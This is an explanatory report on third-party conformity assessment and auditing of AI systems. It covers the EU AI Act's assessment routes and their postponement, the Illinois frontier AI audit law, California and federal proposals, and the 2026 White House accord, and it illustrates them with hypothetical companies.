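# Third-party conformity assessment and rating markets for AI systems

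## What is third-party conformity assessment?

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets requirements written down beforehand. In third-party conformity assessment, the checker is independent of the maker and has no interest in the thing as a buyer or user. Toy-testing laboratories and factory auditors do this work, and most people see the results as a mark on a plug or a label on a fridge. The common vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines the activity as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object can be a product, a service, a process, an organisation, a person, a set of data or a claim, and the assessment can also find that the requirements are not met.

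AI systems are a recent addition to that list. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) gives recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Suppose a hypothetical company, Sifter, sells software that scores job applications. Sifter promises in its brochure that the scores are accurate and do not disadvantage women. An employer considering the software has no obvious way to tell whether that is true.

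### The information problem

Sellers usually know more about quality than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows, with the example of used cars, how this can prevent trade. Suppose that the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. If both sides could see x, every car could be sold at a gain to both. Buyers cannot see it, so all cars sell at a single price, p. Owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, for example, the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer. Lowering the price does not help, because owners then withdraw the better cars, so no cars are sold.

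The market would not collapse completely if buyers valued a car at more than twice what its owner did. But in any market, a claim that bad sellers can make just as easily as good ones gives buyers no reason to pay more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect the same problem among developers of the most capable AI systems, where careful companies bear the cost of safety work and careless ones can make similar claims for less.

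Akerlof lists several remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere. Both work best when the buyer eventually notices poor quality, as a car owner does. Sifter's customer may never notice, because it interviews the applicants the software ranked high and rarely learns about good ones ranked low. That leaves Akerlof's other remedy, licensing and certification, in which someone with the skill to judge quality vouches for it. He adds that the certifier must be credible, and he warns that such institutions tend to concentrate power.

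### Who checks, and how

The terms first, second and third party refer to the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. Sifter's engineers carry out a first-party assessment when they test their own software. The assessment is still first-party if Sifter hires an outside consultant and controls the work. An employer that tries the software on old applications before signing a contract carries out a second-party assessment. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law as second parties, because they represent the interests of users.

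A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. Impartiality means objectivity about the outcome, and an assessor can have one without the other. For example, a laboratory that Sifter does not control, but that earns half its income from Sifter, is a third party with a reason to be lenient.

Assessors gather evidence mainly through testing, inspection and auditing. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, requires children's products to be tested by independent laboratories. Inspection relies more on the inspector's professional judgement, as when the US Department of Agriculture examines meat and poultry for correct labelling and packaging. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018),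 a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, inspection results generally apply only to the items inspected or the batch they came from. Auditing systematically compares records, statements and other evidence with criteria fixed in advance. An auditor at a food factory, for example, might check the cold store's temperature logs against the requirements of the food safety standard.

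A test or audit report is evidence. Someone has to review it, decide whether the object meets the requirements, and issue a statement saying so. The statement is called a declaration of conformity if the supplier issues it and a certification if a third party does. The ENERGY STAR label on an efficient fridge, for example, requires certification. Neither kind of statement gives the buyer a legal guarantee by itself. A rating uses a scale instead of the pass or fail of a certificate. Restaurants in New York post a hygiene grade of A, B or C, which diners can use to compare places that are all allowed to open.

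Third-party assessment costs money, and for many goods a supplier's declaration is enough. Carnahan and Phelps find that such declarations are used where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties deter false declarations, or where bad products can be removed from the market. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists market demand and high risks from non-compliance among the reasons for third-party testing.

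### From the written standard to the market

The chain begins with a standard-setter, who writes the requirements. For Sifter, one requirement might be that two CVs differing only in the applicant's first name must receive scores within a stated margin of each other. This is a performance standard, because it specifies the result and leaves the method to the maker. A design standard would prescribe the method. For example, a rule that water pipes must be copper of a certain gauge excludes a steel pipe that holds the same pressure. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because these leave room for innovation. Their example of a standard that covers too little is an electrical safety standard for a coffee pot that covers the cord but not the heating element. A fairness standard for CV software that covered names but not career breaks would have the same defect.

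An accreditation body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial. It holds certifiers of products to ISO/IEC 17065 and certifiers of management systems to ISO/IEC 17021-1, and must itself follow ISO/IEC 17011. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, arranges this system in five levels, with the accreditation body at level 1 and the product or organisation under assessment at level 5. In some fields, a government does part of the accreditation body's job. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises and audits the laboratories that certify products for workplaces, and EU member states designate the assessors, called notified bodies, that carry out assessments under EU product law.

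An accreditation body declares its own conformity with ISO/IEC 17011, according to Carnahan and Phelps, so the highest level of the accreditation chain depends on a first-party statement. Peer assessment, in which similar bodies review one another, offers some further support. On 1 January 2026, a single organisation replaced the two world associations that had coordinated accreditation, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers and a sister body for laboratories, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

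The accredited assessor then examines Sifter's software and issues a certificate if the evidence is sufficient. The certificate has a scope, which a buyer should read first. It might cover only version 4 of the software, and only for applications in English.

Once products are on sale, a public authority monitors the market. The Consumer Product Safety Commission backs up its testing rule with checks on shops and imports, recalls, and civil and criminal penalties. Certifiers can have duties at this stage too. Those that approve radio transmitters for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must obtain samples from suppliers or the marketplace, check them again and report to the FCC every year.

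### Products, management systems and whole companies

A product certificate covers the product itself, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs part of its business, such as quality control or information security. For a management-system certificate, an auditor compares the company's written policies and procedures with the standard, within an agreed scope, and returns at intervals to check whether staff follow them. A company can hold such a certificate and still sell a faulty product if it follows its procedures but they do not catch the fault.

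The two kinds of assessment are hard to separate for software. CEN-CENELEC report that the EU's earlier medical device directives allowed a manufacturer to rely on examination of the product and control of production. For devices with software, however, notified bodies also expected an assessment of the manufacturer's full quality system, reasoning that nobody can test software exhaustively. The newer regulations don't require that assessment for software devices, but CEN-CENELEC know of no manufacturer of such devices that goes without it. For high-risk AI systems, CEN-CENELEC prefer the product route, ISO/IEC 17065, though a certifier on that route can use audits as well as tests.

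Brundage and colleagues want assessors of leading AI developers to examine the whole company. They call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a company from only one of its parts. For example, a developer may protect its public service with logins and abuse monitoring but leave the stored model exposed to thieves, who could then run it without those protections. A test of the public service would miss this. Assessing the whole company requires access to confidential records and staff, which a product test often doesn't need.

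The timing of an assessment also matters more for software than for a product like a kettle, which changes little after testing. An AI system changes with every update to the model or the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An assessment done before sale therefore goes out of date quickly unless the assessor repeats it, either at fixed intervals or when the supplier makes a major change.

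### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can examine the same company against the same standard and justify very different degrees of confidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) distinguishes two levels an auditor can aim for, reasonable and limited assurance, in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information.

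For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion that the company has complied with the rule in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and states a negative conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied. A hurried reader can easily mistake this for a positive opinion. At Sifter, an auditor working towards reasonable assurance might pick thirty software updates and repeat the fairness tests on each, while one working towards limited assurance might interview the head of quality and check whether the quarterly complaint figures move as expected.

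Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance ranges from barely more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so the IAASB requires the report to summarise what the auditor did. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other, so a vague criterion such as "the software is fair" would fail at both. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate four-level scale for audits of leading AI developers.

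### What Sifter's customer would learn

Under the AI Act, Sifter is the system's provider and the employer, which uses the system, is its deployer. Serban and colleagues list the requirements on the system that the Act's conformity assessment covers: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Sifter can build in a screen where a recruiter reviews each rejection, and an assessor can confirm that the screen works, but the assessment does not establish that the employer's recruiters will read it.

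Each kind of assessment would answer some of the employer's questions about Sifter and leave others open.

| Assessment | What the employer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sifter's own declaration | Which claims Sifter will formally stand behind | Whether anyone without a stake in the sale agrees |
| The employer's trial on past applications | How the software ranks people for this employer's vacancies | How Sifter trained it, and how it treats groups who seldom applied before |
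| Laboratory test with paired CVs | Whether a change of name alters the score in the tested version | Whether high scorers turn out to be good workers |
| Inspection of the installation | Whether logging and the review screen work on the day of the visit | Whether they still work a month later |
| Management-system certificate | That Sifter has procedures for testing updates and handling complaints, and follows them | Whether the current version is accurate or fair |
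| Product certificate | That the certified version meets the standard | By what margin, and anything the standard omits |
| Audit of the whole company | How Sifter protects applicants' data and decides what to release | Whether the software suits these vacancies |
| Rating | How Sifter compares with its rivals | Whether the best of them is good enough |

Suppose Sifter retrains its model six months after the sale. The laboratory report, the product certificate and the employer's own trial now cover only the old version. Until the certifier tests again, the employer has to rely on the management-system certificate, which at least covers how Sifter checks its updates.

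## When must an outside body assess an AI system before it is sold?

Under the EU's AI Act, Sifter could sell its CV-scoring software without any outside body examining it. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment, but Sifter carries it out itself. Outside assessment is compulsory only for some biometric systems, such as software that reads emotions from faces, and for AI in certain products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

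### Which systems are high-risk

Under the AI Act, only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four staff members of the German Accreditation Body, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first is for its use to be listed in Annex III to the Act, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The second is for the system to be a regulated product or a safety component of one, but only if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment.

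A provider whose system appears on the Annex III list may still conclude that it is not high-risk, and no outside body has to confirm that conclusion before the sale. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already completed. Sifter might claim this exemption for a tool that only files applications under the right vacancy. It would have to record its reasons before the sale and register the tool in an EU database, and national authorities could ask to see the reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept these duties.

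### The path through Article 43

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, determines whether an outside body must assess a high-risk AI system before it is sold.

1. AI in a product under one of the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, goes through the procedure in that law. This applies even if the system's use also appears in Annex III.
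2. A system under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed use except biometrics, goes through the internal-control procedure in Annex VI. The provider assesses itself, and no notified body takes part.
3. A biometric system goes through either Annex VI or an assessment by a notified body under Annex VII, as the provider prefers, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that anyone who follows them meets the requirements they cover.
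4. A biometric system must go to a notified body if no such standards exist or if its provider has applied them only in part.

The biometric group consists of remote identification, categorisation of people by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. Common specifications can be used where standards are missing, and a provider that does not apply them must also use a notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines only the restricted part. When the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body.

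### What Sifter does under Annex VI

The internal-control procedure in Annex VI consists of three checks. Sifter first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, which covers matters such as monitoring the software after sale. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it verifies that its design, development and post-sale monitoring of the software match that documentation. If all three checks succeed, Sifter signs an EU declaration of conformity.

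Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires the assessment only once, with no later surveillance of the quality management system. They consider this a serious weakness for systems that keep learning, or whose workings nobody can fully inspect, because so much depends on how the company handles changes and surprises.

### A self-assessment in practice

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out a self-assessment on the facial emotion recognition software in RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's expression. In place of the missing European standards, they used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They assessed two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

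Nobody maintained the original software any longer, so they rebuilt it. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. That accuracy had looked acceptable, but tests then showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when giving all four answers equal probability would produce 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four answers of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4).

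The researchers added a third set of images, labelled the faces by gender, race and age group, and trained a much larger network. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum in their assessment, and confidence rose to 79%. Accuracy was about 70% for women and 66% for men. It was nearly 70% for Caucasian faces and 62% for African-American ones. The researchers judged these gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over. They left this as a known limitation because they could not find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience.

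An outside assessor might have accepted all of this, but the people who built the model also decided which gaps were acceptable. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that independent certification would add validation. This is one small model from an art project, so its figures are weak evidence about commercial products. The problem with the confidence scores applies more widely, because the second check in Annex VI examines documents, and here the documents included accuracy but omitted the fault.

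The exercise also fell well short of legal conformity. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and following it creates no presumption of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the formal assessment procedure. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, would not establish conformity either, because it does not cover the individual system. Because emotion recognition is a biometric use, Article 43 does not allow its provider to self-assess without harmonised standards.

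### What a notified body examines under Annex VII

Suppose a company called Moodlight sells software that reads shoppers' emotions from camera images, and no harmonised standard exists. Moodlight chooses a notified body and applies to it under *Annex VII*, as published by the European Commission. It must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most favourable assessment.

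The notified body assesses Moodlight's quality management system and technical documentation. If its task requires this, the body gets full access to Moodlight's training, validation and testing data, through a remote connection if necessary. It can demand further evidence or further tests. If Moodlight's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

The body may access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and then made a reasoned request. This restriction matters little for some faults. For example, anyone who could see the RIOT model's answers with their probabilities could have measured its low confidence without such access.

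If the system conforms, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, Moodlight has to retrain the system before applying again.

After issuing the certificate, the body must carry out periodic audits to make sure that Moodlight maintains and applies its quality management system. Moodlight must let the body into the premises where design, development and testing take place. The body may test certified systems again during the audits. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits must happen.

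An assessor needs to understand both software and organisations. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends accrediting these assessors to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because the procedure covers more than an audit of the management system. The recommendation is not legally binding.

### Changes and expiry

Under *Article 44* of the EU AI Act, certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and at most five for AI in products. The notified body can extend them after a reassessment.

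A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment on any of the routes, even if the system stays with its current user. If a system goes on learning after the sale, the resulting changes do not count as a substantial modification as long as the provider defined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. Sifter could use this exception if its software learned from recruiters' choices within limits it had set out beforehand.

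Moodlight must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Sifter has no notified body, so it must decide for itself whether retraining its model is a substantial modification.

### AI inside regulated products

For products, the AI Act uses procedures from older laws. Most of these laws use a common set of modules, labelled A to H, which range from checks by the manufacturer alone to a notified body's supervision of a full quality system. The laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests have their own procedures.

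Jacobs and colleagues found that, because of this borrowing, a notified body would have examined the product but not the company's quality management system under some modules. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus added an assessment of that system but dropped the clauses under which notified bodies examine the AI's documentation and data and run their own tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under laws that rely on quality assurance alone, no outsider would then have had to assess the AI system itself. The final law answers both criticisms by keeping those clauses and adding the assessment and surveillance of the quality management system.

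Another of their criticisms still stands. The AI Act counts AI in a product as high-risk only if the law governing that product requires third-party assessment, so exceptions to that requirement also limit what the Act covers. Most custom-made medical devices need no assessment by a notified body, even in the higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom software that informs treatment decisions in which an error could kill the patient. AI in such a device would not count as high-risk, so it would be exempt from the Act's requirements on data, oversight and accuracy as well as from outside assessment. They call for an urgent correction, but the Digital Omnibus did not make one.

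Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI to a product, but it must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside vehicles and aircraft, where the AI Act's assessment rules do not apply. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation already requires third-party assessment of machine-learning components that ensure safety functions and whose behaviour evolves by itself, so these components will still need an outside assessment.

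### Why the EU postponed the rules

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline. In its preamble, the legislators blamed the delay on late standards and guidance, and on member states being slow to set up their authorities. They concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

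The standards come from a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, which missed its original 2025 target. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, one of them, prEN 18285, sets out the phases of an assessment and the evidence for each of the Act's requirements. Another, prEN 18286, covers quality management. Both are still drafts, as the prefix "pr" indicates, so neither creates a presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus also obliges the Commission to request joint standards for AI in products. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expects these to spare companies from following two separate sets.

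If Sifter lawfully sells even one copy of its software before the delayed deadline of 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without a conformity assessment. The Act's requirements apply only once Sifter significantly changes the design. However, providers and users of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may be short for many software companies because they change their products often, but a company with an old and stable product could keep it for years.

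### Getting assessors ready

A certifier cannot assess AI systems under the Act until a member state has designated it as a notified body. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, argued in 2026 that the EU had left almost two years largely unused. It said designation could start only after further implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices before August 2028.

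The Digital Omnibus tries to speed up the designation of assessment bodies. Where the product law provides for it, a body can apply once for designation under both that law and the AI Act. A body that already holds designations under several product laws needs only one under the AI Act. New codes specify what each body may assess, by product law, type of biometric system and underlying technology. A body might therefore be designated to assess emotion recognition systems, but only those that use certain kinds of AI.

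Bodies already designated under a product law may temporarily assess AI in the products it covers if their earlier designation process covered certain of the AI Act's requirements for assessors. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for products begin. It is unclear whether a body could continue assessing if its application is still pending when the power ends.

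The Commission's AI Office takes charge of the outside assessment for some systems, mainly biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or integrates into a very large online platform. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. It can withdraw the task if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly.

### How much outside work this creates

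Outside assessment is compulsory for only a narrow range of AI systems, and much of the work will go to firms that already certify products. A notified body for medical devices will have more to examine when a device contains AI, but it would have assessed many of those devices anyway. Biometrics is the only area where the AI Act creates new demand for assessors. That demand may fall once the standards are complete, because a provider that applies them in full can choose to assess its own system. The delay in finishing the standards, which also delayed the whole law, is for now the main reason a company like Moodlight would need a notified body.

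The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to recruitment, education and the other uses in Annex III without a new act of Parliament and Council, although either of them can object. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Assessors have little reason to build that capacity for recruitment software while the law lets companies like Sifter assess their own products.

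## What do American laws and agreements require of outside AI auditors?

American rules on outside AI auditors mostly apply to the companies that train the largest models, not to products like Sifter's. They call for repeated audits of a company instead of a certificate before each sale. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, which start in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Under both the Illinois law and the White House promise, a developer can release a model before any auditor has examined it. Federal proposals differ on whether auditors should need a licence.

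### Whom the Illinois law covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It follows the pattern of earlier laws in California and New York, which require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither of those states requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's legislators considered requiring audits in the state's RAISE Act but dropped the idea, and Virginia opted for a study.

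Illinois requires audits only of "large frontier developers." To be one, a company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. That many operations would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, almost four months. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, which excludes a small firm like Sifter even if it adapts someone else's very large model.

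A company can therefore train a very powerful model without needing an audit, as long as its revenue stays low. Suppose a developer first takes in more than $500 million in 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2029, and its audit duty begins 90 days later, in April.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic under the Act if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must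 cover ten subjects, including how the developer recognises a dangerous model, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. Its requirements include the framework, a public report with each new model, regular summaries to the state government about the risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because Lodestar writes its own framework, part of the audit checks whether the company has kept its own promises. The audit does not cover the duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours, which is in Section 15.

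The auditor does not approve particular models for release. Lodestar could release a model in March and replace it before the auditor first examines the release decision the following winter. The Act requires the developer to hire an auditor every year and to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

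### Who may audit, and with what access

Lodestar chooses its auditor, and no state agency has to approve the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have written detailed standards. The Act names no such standards for AI safety and does not specify whether the auditor should aim for reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have complied.

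Lodestar and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. Lodestar may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The Act does not define a financial interest. Owning shares in Lodestar would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would. No clause expressly stops a firm from auditing controls it helped design, or limits how many years in a row it can serve. But the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit and describe how the firm manages those conflicts.

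The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything Lodestar has published under the Act. Lodestar may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make the auditor's work harder to check later. The clause does not mention tests of the models or interviews with staff. An auditor who wanted either would have to argue that the Act implies it, or write it into the contract.

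### The report and the penalties

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have been given enough power. The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, and list the people involved.

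The Act leaves "substantially" undefined. Suppose Lodestar's framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before every release, and an auditor finds that the company skipped it for one of nine releases. One auditor might call this substantial compliance with a single deviation, while another might conclude that the company broke its main promise by releasing an untested model. Readers of an audit will probably learn more from its list of deviations than from its overall finding.

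Lodestar must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself, to protect such things as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the permitted redactions still apply, so they may see no more than the public does. Another clause protects any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the Illinois General Assembly expected officials to obtain some.

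A developer that does not get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. A company that breaks its own framework violates the Act, so a critical report could give the attorney general grounds for a case. The report is not itself a violation, though, and does not force the company to withdraw a model. The Act sets no penalty for careless auditors.

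Penalties this small are unlikely to worry a large developer. The published report may have more effect, because customers, insurers and investors can read it.

### California's designated assessors and registry

Two California measures address who is fit to assess AI, which Illinois leaves to developers. SB 813 provides for state-designated private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but developers do not have to use them. The rules for designating IVOs are due by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins. AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, and its 2025 version would also have let people report misconduct by registered auditors.

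A registry helps customers identify an auditor, but being listed does not by itself show that the auditor is competent. Designation requires the state to evaluate the auditor first, as EU member states do with notified bodies.

### The liability shield that SB 813 lost

SB 813 originally gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. Under an early version by State Senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Later versions dropped this presumption and made certification purely voluntary, with no specified benefit in court.

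An injured person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The Californian presumption would have made this harder, because the certificate would have counted as proof of care until the injured person produced enough evidence to overcome it. The EU's presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's own requirements, whereas California's would have applied in lawsuits by people the product had harmed.

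Supporters of such a shield can argue that it gives developers a financial reason to get certified. Suppose a certificate costs Lodestar $5 million, and the company expects a $200 million lawsuit that it has a 30% chance of losing. If the presumption cuts that chance to 20%, the certificate saves Lodestar an expected $20 million. Without the presumption, Lodestar needs some other reason to pay for it. A shield also makes the law more predictable. Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI, and they judge a developer's care only after the harm. A certifier can tell the developer in advance how much care is enough, and can raise its requirements as the technology changes.

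Lodestar saves $20 million however strict its certifier is, so it gains most by choosing the cheapest and most lenient one the state will accept. The shield would also cover faults the certifier missed, and an injured person might have to pay experts to show that the certifier was wrong.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and a critic of voluntary AI safety measures. He believes that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm from AI. If he is right, a liability shield would weaken one of the few ways to reduce that harm.

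If certifiers require more care than a court would, injured people lose little from the shield, and the extra care prevents some injuries. The shield lowers the standard of care if certifiers require less. California's legislators would have had to grant the shield before any designated certifier had a record to judge. Without the shield, a developer can still offer its certificate to a court as evidence of care, and the court can decide how much weight to give it.

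### Federal proposals

A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would require audits by licensed IVOs twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. A company that updated its model weekly would still make about 26 changes between audits. The licensing requirement is the bigger difference, because it would stop developers from deciding for themselves whether their auditors were competent.

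Anthropic prefers a lighter approach. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which would not require evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. OpenAI supports another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

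Licensing can delay audits, because a developer cannot comply with an audit duty until someone has a licence. The EU's slow designation of notified bodies shows how long it can take to approve assessors in a new field. A licensing authority would also have power over which critics get to examine a company, and people already disagree about who can be trusted. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. A government that shared this objection could refuse those evaluators a licence, however good their technical work was.

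Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in July 2026, Rubio-Licht reports. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Testing before release would be closer to the EU's system than annual audits are, but an organisation that depended on a few large developers would find it hard to fail one of their models.

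### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

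The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company must hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and must aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that had not yet examined anything.

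Nobody can enforce these promises the way Illinois can enforce its law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but that seems unlikely to happen soon, because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. For now, the main pressure on the companies is political. The task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, can ask them about their progress, and a company that broke its word would embarrass itself before an administration it needs for other things.

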